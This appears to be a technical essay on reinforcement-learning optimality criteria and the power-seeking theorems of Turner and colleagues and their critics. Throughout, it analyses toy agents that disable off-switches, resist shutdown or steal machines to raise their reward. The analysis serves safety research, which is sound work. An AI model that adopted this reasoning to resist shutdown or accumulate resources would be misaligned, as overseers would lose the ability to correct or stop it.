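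Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety work at Google DeepMind and co-wrote MONA, finds some reassurance in the horizons that developers are likely to use. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he expected reinforcement learning to cover "a week or a month at most". By default, he argued, this should teach a system to seek a high score within that period, whereas a plan to take over the world would need a goal that extends much further. He didn't rule out a system generalizing from short tasks to longer goals. Whether trained agents adopt the horizon of their training at all is an empirical question.

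A month can be a long time for a fast agent. If the robot acts once a minute, it has 43,200 steps in 30 days. If its score is its total output over that period, without discounting, it does best by spending half of those steps acquiring about 1,080 machines. Shah's argument holds only if seizing power takes much longer than a month, which is more plausible for today's systems than for one that could do years of human work in a week.

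## Average reward and conversions between criteria

A robot that discounts its rewards stops acquiring machines once the next one would delay its output for too long. If it maximizes its average reward per step instead, no finite delay gives it a reason to stop, because a finite period has no effect on the long-run average.

### Gain and relative value

A policy's long-run average reward is usually called its gain. The robot's gain is 1 if it works without extra machines and 2 if it acquires one machine first. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 12* (2015) points out that any initial period affects the gain only through the state the system is in when that period ends.

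Relative value measures how good that state is. Write ρ* for the highest possible gain. The relative value of a state *s* is the total amount by which future rewards exceed ρ* or fall short of it, if the agent starts from *s* and follows an optimal policy:

$$h(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (r_t - \rho^*) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Suppose there is only one machine to acquire. The best gain is then 2. A robot without the machine earns 2 less than this in each of the 20 steps it takes to acquire it, so its relative value is −40. A robot with the machine has a relative value of 0. Having the machine is therefore worth 40 units of work, although the reward function gives nothing for having it.

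*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses relative value to separate means from ends. In its main example, an agent can move around a loop of three states. It earns nothing in the first, loses 1 in the second and earns a large reward in the third. Leaving the first state takes a long time. If the large reward is 20 and the agent has a 1 percent chance per step of leaving the first state, the best average reward is about 0.19 per step. The relative value of the second state is then about 18.6 higher than that of the first, even though the second state has the lowest reward of the three.

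Now suppose the designer mistakes some of this usefulness for reward and gives the second state +1 instead of −1. Under the mistaken reward, the agent can earn 1 per step by staying in that state, but only about 0.21 by going around the loop. So it stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. The paper shows that a program can make the same mistake when it learns rewards from people's choices, because people choose partly according to where a step will lead.

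### Any finite cost for a permanent improvement

If 1,000 machines are available, the robot acquires all of them. Each machine adds 1 unit per step forever, so the best gain is 1,001 units per step. The robot produces nothing for its first 20,000 steps.

It would do the same if each machine took a million steps to acquire. Suppose an agent can give up *C* units of reward once to raise its reward by δ at every later step. Averaged over *H* steps, the loss is *C*/*H*, which shrinks toward zero as *H* grows, while the improvement stays close to δ. Giving up 1 million units for an improvement of 0.001 per step takes a billion steps to break even, but an average-reward agent still gains from it.

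A one-time fine for each machine therefore can't deter the robot, however large the fine is. But a recurring charge of more than 1 unit for every step the robot keeps a machine can deter it, because keeping the machine would then lower the robot's average reward.

With no limit on the number of machines, the robot has no best fixed plan. Stopping at any number is worse than stopping at one more, and a robot that never stops acquiring machines never does any work, so its average is 0. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses a similar example from a textbook by Martin Puterman. In state *i*, an agent can stay and earn 1 − 1/*i* per step, or spend a step earning nothing to move to state *i* + 1. No deterministic rule that depends only on the current state reaches an average of 1, but the agent can reach it by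 staying for one step in state 1, two steps in state 2, and so on. If the robot alternates 20 steps of work with acquiring another machine, its average grows without limit, although it spends half its time acquiring machines.

Xia and colleagues also give a version with costs, in which staying in state *i* costs 1/*i* per step and moving on costs nothing. The best policy in this version is to move on forever. The best policy differs between the two versions because the agent scores worse while moving than while staying put in the reward version and better in the cost version, not because the sign changed. If a designer assigns no cost to accumulation and a small cost to everything else, an optimal agent may accumulate forever and never use what it has.

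### Waiting without loss

Waiting also doesn't lower the robot's average reward. It can idle for a million steps before acquiring the first of its 1,000 machines and still have an average reward of 1,001. The criterion therefore determines how many machines the robot ends up with but not when it gets them.

No fixed period of observation is enough for an overseer to be sure of an agent's long-run behavior. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) shows why with an example in which the environment switches randomly between two states. One policy earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other policy does the reverse. If the environment starts in the first state, leaves it with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.0005, the first policy has the higher expected total for about 2,600 steps.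 But its long-run average is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the second. Smaller probabilities can make this misleading period arbitrarily long.

Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call average reward "often too asymptotic" for this kind of reason. The standard remedy is to break ties. A policy's bias is the same sum as relative value, calculated with that policy's own rewards and average. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among those with the highest gain. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that every bias-optimal policy is gain-optimal, but the reverse isn't always true.

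With 1,000 machines on offer, each idle step lowers the robot's bias by 1,001, so a bias-optimal robot starts acquiring machines immediately. Its bias is −20,020,000 because its reward falls 1,001 short of its long-run average, or gain, in each of the first 20,000 steps. Acquiring fewer machines would reduce this loss but also lower the gain, which bias optimality maximizes first. Bias optimality therefore rules out delay but doesn't reduce the number of machines the robot acquires.

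Gain and bias also describe how a discounted score behaves as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the formula

$$V_{\gamma}^{\pi}(s) = \frac{\rho^{\pi}(s)}{1-\gamma} + b^{\pi}(s) + \text{error},$$

where *b* is the bias and the error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. For a robot that acquires one machine, the first two terms at γ = 0.99 are 200 and −40. Their sum is 160, close to the exact score of about 164. At γ = 0.999 they are 2,000 and −40, so the early loss matters much less.

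Some policies remain tied even after comparing their biases. In one of Dewanto and Gallagher's examples, two policies have the same gain and bias because each earns a total of 2 before reaching a terminal state with no further reward, but one earns it sooner. Blackwell optimality separates them by requiring a policy to be optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that such a policy is always average-optimal too.

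The robot with 1,000 machines on offer acquires all of them without delay if γ is above a threshold of about 0.99995. If the number of machines is unlimited, no such threshold exists, because a higher γ always justifies acquiring more.

These refinements depend on exact ties in long-run average reward. In an example by Boone and Tuynman, one policy has an average of 2 and another has 2 + θ. The first is better if θ is zero, because of its early rewards, but the second is better if θ is positive, however small. No statistical test can establish that θ is exactly zero. Boone and Tuynman's learning algorithm becomes ever more likely to recommend the right policy, but in a case like this no rule can certify in finite time that the recommended policy is right.

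### Survival at any price or at none

Permanent shutdown lowers the long-run average because the robot loses reward at every later step. Suppose the robot has no machines to acquire, earns 1 per step while working and 0 while off, and has a 1 percent chance at each step that someone presses its off switch, until it disables the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, someone will eventually press it, and its average is 0. If it tries to disable the switch, its average is the probability that it succeeds before someone presses it.

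Even if disabling the switch takes 1,000 steps, the robot has a reason to try. Its chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 23,000, which gives an average reward of about 0.00004 instead of 0. A one-time penalty of a trillion wouldn't change this, so the fixed penalty in Saklakov's model never deters this robot, although a large enough one can deter an agent that discounts future rewards. If the robot instead had to guard the switch forever to keep it disabled, it would give up any share of its output less than 100% to do so.

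*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes a claim by Turner and colleagues that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". In this example, the result depends on that condition. Suppose that whatever the robot does, there is still a one-in-a-billion chance at each step that someone presses the switch. The robot can then expect to run for about a billion steps, but someone will eventually press the switch, so every policy has an average reward of 0. The robot therefore has no reason to protect the switch, disable it, acquire machines or even work. If it can eliminate the risk entirely, it will give up any finite amount of reward to do so.

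A designer couldn't test which of these cases applies, since a risk of zero and a risk of one in a billion look the same over any practical period. The robot can also earn a positive average reward without ever reducing the risk to zero, as long as the risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent, and the robot alternates 20 steps of work with 20 steps that together halve the risk. It then has about a 45 percent chance of never being switched off, and an average reward of about 0.22. Any plan that lets the risk settle above zero has an average reward of 0.

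An average-reward agent also stops being indifferent to shutdown if it breaks ties by bias. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that when every policy ends in a terminal state with zero reward, every gain is zero and bias becomes the expected total reward. The robot expects to produce 100 units at a 1 percent risk and 1,000 at 0.1 percent, so it would give up as many as 900 units to reduce the risk that much. Engineers who add this tie-breaking rule to stop an agent from wasting time may therefore cause it to resist shutdown.

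Under average reward, as with the other criteria, the stopping value determines whether an agent seeks or avoids shutdown. A robot that receives −1 per step while on and 0 while off will give up any finite amount of reward to make sure it gets shut down.

The more the robot already produces, the less risk it will accept to get another machine, because it has more to lose. Suppose it produces *m* units per step and is safe from shutdown if it doesn't steal. Stealing a machine would add one unit per step, but with probability *q* people would respond by shutting the robot down for good. Stealing raises its expected average output if (1 − *q*)(*m* + 1) is greater than *m*, or equivalently if *q* is below 1/(*m* + 1). The robot would therefore accept a risk of almost 50 percent to go from 1 unit to 2, but only about 0.1 percent to go from 1,000 units to 1,001.

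A temporary shutdown has a different effect. Suppose people press the switch with a 1 percent chance at each working step, keep the robot off for 50 steps and then restart it. The robot works for an average of 100 steps between outages, so its average reward is 2/3. Preventing a single press would not change this average, because one outage lasts only a finite time. But permanently disabling the switch would raise the average to 1, so the robot would accept any finite one-time loss of reward to do so, or a loss of up to 1/3 of a unit per step indefinitely. An overseer who tested the robot's response to one press could easily miss this incentive.

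### From discounted to shortest-path

Mathematicians often rewrite a problem with one criterion as an equivalent problem with another, so we can infer less about an agent from the name of its criterion than we might expect from these results.

Hansen describes a standard way to turn a discounted problem into a shortest-path problem. The conversion multiplies every transition probability by γ and assigns the remaining probability, 1 − γ, to a transition into a new goal state, where the run ends. It also replaces each reward with a cost of the opposite sign and removes the discounting. A run lasts at least *t* steps with probability γᵗ, the same factor that discounting applied to a reward *t* steps away, so each policy's expected total cost is the negative of its original expected discounted reward.

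At γ = 0.99, the converted run has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average. Every policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and is therefore proper. But a robot with positive rewards gains nothing by reaching the goal, because ending the run only stops its production and, unlike the robot with a quota, it receives no penalty for each unfinished step. It acquires four machines, exactly as the discounted robot does.

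Dewanto and Gallagher interpret the same 1 − γ as a chance of random termination, and give "someone shutting down a robot" as an example. This interpretation requires termination to be independent of the agent's actions. They warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or the action.

### From average reward to shortest-path

An average-reward problem never ends, so converting it into a shortest-path problem requires adding an endpoint. *A New Value Iteration Method for the Average Cost Dynamic Programming Problem* (Bertsekas, 1998) uses a state that the agent keeps returning to under every policy. It makes the first return to this state the goal and subtracts the best average reward from the reward at each step.

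Suppose a robot keeps returning to a charging dock. It can make short trips, which take 10 steps and produce 6 units, or long trips, which take 40 steps and produce 32. Short trips average 0.6 units per step and long trips average 0.8. If we subtract the higher average, 0.8, for each step, a short trip scores 6 − 8 = −2 and a long trip scores 32 − 32 = 0. Maximizing the total for a single trip then gives the same choice as maximizing the long-run average.

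The designer needs to know the best average for this subtraction, but can find it by trial. With a guess of 0.5, the best trip scores 12, and a positive score means that the robot can average more than the guess. With a guess of 0.9, the short trip scores −3 and the long one −4. The guess is too high because both scores are negative, and it makes the robot wrongly choose the short trip. Bertsekas proves that the best score from the dock is zero only when the guess equals the best average.

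This method subtracts from each step's reward the average reward the robot could earn by using its time well. If it could earn 1,001 per step with 1,000 machines, a step of ordinary work with no machines would score 1 − 1,001 = −1,000. The incentive to acquire machines still comes from the long-run average, but it now appears as an incentive to escape large negative scores.

The conversion can fail if the robot has an off-switch, because a robot that stays off never returns to the dock. Suppose an engineer uses the conversion anyway and treats shutdown as the end of the trip, with a score of zero. The long trip consists of 4 steps of travel, 32 steps of work and 4 steps back. When the robot reaches the work site, the rest of the trip is worth 32 − 28.8 = 3.2, so it would give up as much as 3.2 to avoid being switched off. When it starts back, only 4 steps without output remain, worth −3.2,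 so it prefers to be switched off. In the original problem, permanent shutdown at any point in the trip would lower its average from 0.8 to 0, and it would give up any finite amount of reward to prevent that. To preserve this incentive, the engineer would also have to keep subtracting 0.8 forever for each step the robot is off.

### Back to discounting

*On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2017) gives conditions for converting in the other direction. For total costs in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the run must last at most some fixed number *K* of steps on average, whatever the starting state and policy. The conversion then rescales the costs and the transition probabilities.

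A job that always takes three steps, each with a cost of 1, shows how this works:

1. Give each state a number μ that is at least the expected number of steps left under any policy. Here μ is 3, 2 and 1.
2. Divide the cost in each state by its μ, which gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1.
3. Choose a discount factor of at least (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 2/3 here.
4. Multiply each transition probability by the μ of the next state, and divide by the discount factor times the μ of the current state. The first transition keeps a probability of 1, and the second falls to 3/4.
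5. Send any leftover probability to a new terminal state with no cost.

The total discounted cost is now 1 from every state. Multiplying it by μ gives 3, 2 and 1, the original costs of finishing. Feinberg and Huang prove that the optimal actions are also the same in both problems. The rescaled costs and probabilities offset the discounting, so the agent is as committed to finishing as before, even though a discount factor of 2/3 would normally describe a very impatient agent.

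The condition on *K* excludes some of the cases that matter most for shutdown. The robot with a quota doesn't meet this condition if it can idle forever. It also doesn't meet it if the penalty for an unfilled quota continues after a press, because the run then never ends.

For average costs, Feinberg and Huang's conversion requires bounded costs and a state that the agent reaches within a bounded expected time from every starting state and under every policy. After a similar rescaling, the discounted score from that state equals the best long-run average. But if nobody can restart the robot after a press, no other state is reachable from the off state, so the off state has to be the one that every policy reaches. The condition therefore holds only if the robot can't avoid shutdown forever, in which case its average is the same whatever it does. If the robot can remove the risk of shutdown,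 and so would accept any loss to do it, the conversion doesn't apply.

### Stops the agent can influence

A model can represent a 1 percent chance of ending per step in several ways, including as a discount factor or as a chance that people press the switch. The robot without machines scores 100 if it has no switch and γ = 0.99. It also scores 100 if it doesn't discount but people press its switch with a probability of 1 percent per step, whatever the robot does. It ranks all its policies the same way in both cases, and has no reason to interfere with the switch in either.

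If the second robot could influence the probability of a press, halving it would raise the expected total from 100 to 200, so the robot would give up as many as 100 units to do so. The risk is still 1 percent until the robot acts, but the robot now has an incentive to resist shutdown that an ordinary discount factor can't represent.

Engineers who fold the risk of shutdown into the discount factor may therefore leave out of their model the possibility that the agent resists shutdown. Saklakov's formula uses separate factors for the discount, γ, and the chance of avoiding shutdown, 1 − *p*. The agent can raise only 1 − *p*, by making shutdown less likely.

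The discounted form can still represent resistance to shutdown if the discount factor varies with the state and the action, as in models that Feinberg and Huang describe. Disabling the switch would then lead to states with a higher discount factor, and the robot would have an incentive to reach them. This is the same incentive as before, but it now comes from the discount factor instead of the chance of shutdown.

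Changing only the criterion can still change what an agent does. With the same rewards and transitions, the robot acquires no machines at γ = 0.9, four at γ = 0.99 and all 1,000 under average reward. A conversion preserves the robot's choices only because something else changes along with the criterion. To predict whether an agent will resist shutdown, a designer needs to know how the objective scores the time after shutdown and whether the agent's actions can change the chance of shutdown, and can't infer either from the criterion's name.

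## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The robot with the off-switch has a known reward, so we can work out under each criterion whether it will protect its switch or acquire machines. We usually don't know what reward functions future agents will have. Turner and colleagues therefore fix the environment and ask which actions are best under most possible reward functions. They prove separate results for discounted and average reward, and the average-reward results cover many more environments.

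### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function *R*. The best discounted score an agent can get from state *s*, written *V*\*, measures how well it could achieve that goal from there. They average this over many reward functions and write the result in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

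The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a weighted average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

The main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, go left or go right, and it can never return to that state. Shutting down puts it in the off state for good. Left and right each lead through an entrance state, where it can't stay, into a room with two more states. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one state, and if it moves to the other it has to return on the next step.

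Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the off state, the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the POWER there is 1/2. From either inner state of the right-hand room, the agent can keep the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so the POWER there is 2/3. If the agent can reach any of *n* states in one step and stay there, POWER is *n*/(*n*+1). Going from one option to two therefore adds about 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.0001.

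The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 are the same at every γ, but POWER in the left-hand room depends on γ. In the state where the agent can stay, POWER is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and falls to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1. If the other state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every second step, which matters more to a patient agent.

The off state gets a random reward like any other state, so the definition of POWER doesn't set the value of stopping to zero. The off state has low POWER only because the agent has no choices there. If every reward function in the average rewarded only being off, the off state would have the highest POWER.

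### Counting shuffled reward functions

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average, so Turner and colleagues defined "most reward functions" without choosing a distribution. A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions produced by shuffling which state gets which reward. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions satisfy it as satisfy its opposite.

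A reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere has eight versions in its orbit, one for each state that could have the reward. Under average reward, shutting down is strictly best only in the version that rewards being off. In four versions the reward is inside a room, so shutting down is worse than going there. In the other three, the reward is in the starting state or an entrance. The agent passes through these states at most once, so its average reward is zero whatever it does.

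Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives an example with a larger orbit. Its eight states have rewards of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with the 3 assigned to being shut down. These rewards can be arranged in 1,680 distinct ways. Under average reward, shutting down is the only best choice in 321 arrangements, ties for best in 149, and isn't best in 1,210. So avoiding shutdown is best in about 72 percent of the arrangements, but not in Thorstad's original one.

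An exact tie also satisfies this definition of "most". If every state has the same reward, for example, the orbit has only one version, and all of the agent's choices are equally good.

### Results for every discount factor

Proposition 6.9 shows that, at every γ from 0 to 1, most reward functions favor an action that keeps more options open, provided that the environment has a strict symmetry. The options that follow this action must include an exact copy of the options that follow the other action, with the same timing, after the states are relabeled.

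In the example, the right-hand room includes a copy of the left-hand one. Whenever a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the left-hand room's rewards with those of its copy makes going right strictly better. Each version of the reward function that favors the left therefore corresponds to a different version that favors the right, so at least as many versions favor the right as the left.

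Going right may be optimal only slightly more often than going left, though. If two states have a reward of 1 and the other six have 0, there are 28 versions. At γ = 0.9, going right is optimal and going left isn't in 10 of them, and the reverse is true in 8. In the remaining 10, the two directions are equally good or shutting down is better than both.

Thorstad applies this result to shutdown in the same example, but the example lacks the symmetry the result requires. Shutting down puts the agent in its final state after one step, whereas going right first takes it through an entrance where it can't stay, so no relabeling makes the two options the same. There are 28 ways to give two of the eight states a reward of 0 and the other six a reward of 1. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, going right is optimal and shutting down isn't in 6 of these, while the reverse is true in 7. If the agent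 could stay in the entrance, the proposition would apply and the count would be 6 to 6.

### Results for average reward

Under average reward, the single step in the entrance no longer matters. With the same two zeros and six ones, there are 7 versions where going right is optimal and shutting down isn't, and only 1 where the reverse is true.

Theorem 6.13 uses this by comparing only the long-run patterns an agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or alternating between two. If one set of patterns includes a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns, then most reward functions favor ending up in the larger set. The time the agent takes to get there doesn't matter.

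Corollary 6.14 assumes even less. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any of two or more states. For each of those states, most reward functions favor, or at least don't oppose, ending up somewhere else. For example, an average-reward robot will tend not to idle forever in one particular spot in a room, although it may pass through that spot. An agent can't leave shutdown, however, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering.

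Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns of play, so most reward functions favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The tendency is stronger when the agent has more alternatives. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, shutting down is best about 24 percent of the time in the eight-state example. If the agent could choose between the off state and 999 other states in which to stay, shutting down would be best 1 time in 1,000.

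### What happens between the two criteria

At γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the next state's reward. In the eight-state example, each of the agent's three actions leads to a different state. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each action has a one in three chance of being best, and the number of options beyond the next state makes no difference. The agent still avoids shutdown two times in three, but only because two of the three actions lead elsewhere.

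Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously near γ = 1, so if an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether a similar result holds for optimal behavior, which would mean that a very patient discounted agent avoids shutdown under most reward functions, as an average-reward agent does.

In the example with two zeros and six ones, even at γ = 0.999999, shutting down is better than going right in seven versions and worse in six. Under average reward, it is better in only one and worse in seven. In six of the seven versions where shutting down is better under discounting, its only advantage is avoiding a single unrewarded step in the entrance. That advantage is tiny, but any difference is enough to determine the optimal policy, and counting versions ignores its size.

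For a single reward function, as with Blackwell optimality, an agent with a high enough γ makes a choice that is also best under average reward. But the threshold depends on the rewards and the delays, so we can't tell from a "high" discount factor alone whether the average-reward results apply to an agent.

Even the action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one. In another of the paper's examples, one path leads to three possible final states and has a POWER of 3/4. A second path leads to only two of those states and has a POWER of 2/3, but it reaches them sooner. If the best of the three states is one of those two, which happens two-thirds of the time, the agent should take the path with less POWER.

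Both POWER and these counts assume that the agent finds the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person who doesn't know the numbers has the power to win. They suggest averaging over the policies an agent would find. Suppose an agent could reach five final states but knows how to reach only three. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 5/6 by the original definition and 3/4 by the revised one. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the main argument to agents that don't choose optimally.

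### Computing POWER on a grid

In 2022, Harris studied POWER in small grids and mazes, which led to an open-source toolkit called POWERplay. The agent could stay put or move to a neighboring cell, and each cell's reward was a random number between 0 and 1. In one maze at γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction, regardless of location. At γ = 0.99, it was highest in a few cells near the center, from which the agent could reach every other cell fairly quickly. In a larger, irregular grid with 220 cells, the highest POWER also shifted toward central positions as γ increased.

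How much distant options add to POWER depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose a corridor of 20 cells leads to a choice among 99 cells in which the agent can stay. At γ = 0.9, the POWER at the start of the corridor is about 0.56, less than the 0.67 of a state with just two such cells nearby. At γ = 0.99, it is about 0.90. The start of the corridor has more POWER than the state with two nearby cells only if γ is above about 0.95.

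In later experiments with two agents, the agents tended to compete over useful positions even when their goals didn't conflict. This fits the idea that patient agents would want the same few positions. But the agents in these grids gain POWER from their position, which isn't the same as having money or machines.

### Why resources are still a conjecture

None of the theorems proves the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that patient agents tend to accumulate resources, because an MDP does not specify which states contain more resources. A resource raises POWER only if having it lets the agent reach more states, or reach them sooner.

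The robot can gain resources and lose POWER. Suppose ten machines are available, each number of machines is one state, and the robot can't get rid of a machine once it has it. We leave out the off-switch and the time spent acquiring machines, and give each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A robot with no machines can end up with any number from 0 to 10, so its POWER under average reward is 11/12. A robot with all ten has only one possible future, so its POWER is 1/2, the same as that of the off state in the earlier example. With these random rewards, having all ten machines is best only 1 time in 11.

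If the robot could sell its machines, or use them to build many different things, having more of them would let it reach more states, and the conjecture would be more plausible. Money and energy are like this in the real world. That is a reasonable argument for the conjecture, but it depends on what people and machines can do with money and energy, and doesn't follow from the symmetry of an MDP.

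### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't address what the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters mainly once an agent is already doing this, because it explains why people might not be able to stop the agent but not why it would start. An agent could also have a great deal of POWER and use it for good, such as to save the whales.

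He adds that agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that an agent will steal because money is useful, but it is less helpful for an agent like the robot, whose reward counts only units of work and so includes nothing that weighs against theft.

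Gaining power is also different from taking it from others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and none has taken any from the others. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way. An agent that wants to keep running while people want to turn it off is in such a contest, but only over the off switch.

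One of Thorstad's objections uses an environment he calls Dreamland. Suppose a designer replaces the single off state in the eight-state example with a large network of harmless states, such as different stages of counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states in which the agent can stay, and every state in the example gets an independent random reward, the best place to end up is in Dreamland about 97 percent of the time. Most agents would then go to Dreamland, by the same counting argument that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

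Thorstad sees two possible replies. Someone could accept the result, in which case there is an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, so Dreamland would be no more attractive than being off. He has some sympathy for the second reply but points out that it gives up the method of counting states.

The reply seems right, but it also applies to states outside the dream. If an agent gives all 100 dream states the same reward, they amount to one option. Likewise, a thousand rooms that differ only in wall color are one option for an agent that doesn't care about color. The number of distinct options depends on how many differences the reward function responds to, and designers rarely choose one that responds to every difference.

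### Random desires and uncertain outcomes

Gallow also assumes that nobody knows the agent's goals, but he finds weaker biases and no general bias toward survival or resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Sia assigns a value to each complete way the world could turn out, including what Sia did along the way, whereas Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states.

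In a single choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, so there is no bias toward survival when the only options are surviving and not surviving. The bias toward leaving less to chance arises only when there are three or more actions. When an action has many possible outcomes, its expected value is an average in which very good and very bad outcomes tend to cancel out. An action with one certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

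When Sia makes a series of choices, there is also a bias toward early actions that leave more choices for later, because an action that allows more plans is more likely to allow the best one. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result. But plans for gaining power may also leave more to chance, which creates a bias against them. When a commenter in a forum discussion of a draft asked which bias would be stronger, Gallow replied, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out in your particular decision."

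How often shutting down is best depends on both the number of plans that staying on allows and the uncertainty of each option's outcome. Suppose that shutting down has one certain outcome, and staying on allows 100 plans with one certain outcome each. If Sia's value for each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve, shutting down is best 1 time in 101. If each plan instead has 100 equally likely outcomes of its own, the plans' expected values lie much closer to the average, and shutting down is best about 40 percent of the time. If shutting down also had 100 equally likely outcomes, it would again be best 1 time in 101.

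So in this model, a bias toward survival depends partly on whether the world is more predictable with the agent or without it. Gallow suggests that if Sia is highly novel and disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. The average-reward theorems don't show this effect in the eight-state example, because every action there has only one possible result.

Like Thorstad, Gallow doesn't infer that agents will pursue something from the fact that it is useful, since the pursuit may fail or have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow's objection is fair when we know nothing about those desires, but once we know the reward function, as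 we do for the robot, we can calculate how large the drawbacks are.

### A version without rewards at every step

Tarsney objects that the reinforcement learning theorems assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards for separate steps. This doesn't quite describe the theorems of Turner and colleagues, whose strongest results about shutdown use average reward. But both criteria score a run by combining rewards from separate steps, and an agent's goal may not be expressible as such a combination.

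Tarsney therefore uses a decision tree, in which an agent makes choices, chance events happen, and only the final outcome has a value. Each strategy gives the agent a set of probabilities for the outcomes. He measures the power of a position by which sets of probabilities the agent can choose from there. He then considers agents whose values for the outcomes are random, with no outcome favored in advance.

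If one position allows everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options let the agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other, every agent that cares at all about the outcome will choose the first position. Such an agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

These results are very general because they follow from a simple fact. An agent that gains new options without losing any or giving up anything else can't do worse by its own measure. This is true whether it minimizes a total cost, maximizes a discounted return or maximizes an average. The choice of criterion matters once the agent has to give something up for the new options, as the robot does for its machines. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs.

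His argument for survival assumes that the agent values doing nothing while alive exactly as much as being dead. A living agent can still choose to do nothing, so survival seems to allow everything that death does and usually more. The assumption fails for a robot that loses a point for every step it runs, because standing idle can't earn it the score for being off. The same assumption explains much of his disagreement with Gallow. If the outcome includes whether the agent was alive, then idling and being dead are different outcomes, and an agent that survives gives up the second.

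Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one prefers the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, because the second gives it only an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 9.

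Such cases matter less if an agent has a chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens, since that much control makes nearly any goal easier to achieve. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than for agents with many rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up other good things. He makes an exception for agents of the first kind that already expect a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a great deal to gain power.

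### Do designers choose at random?

Turner and colleagues count each shuffled version of a reward function equally, though they acknowledge that designers are more likely to choose some versions than others. The count ignores the fact that designers usually try to write a good reward function. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find a version that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

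Thorstad's earlier working paper argues that this difficulty must be argued for separately. A count of all possible reward functions describes what would happen if designers used no judgment, so it shows at most that they should use some. His later paper compares this to someone deciding whether to help an old woman across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two actions would make robbery attractive, but a decent person isn't lucky to have avoided that swap. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates more bad ways to assign the values, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous.

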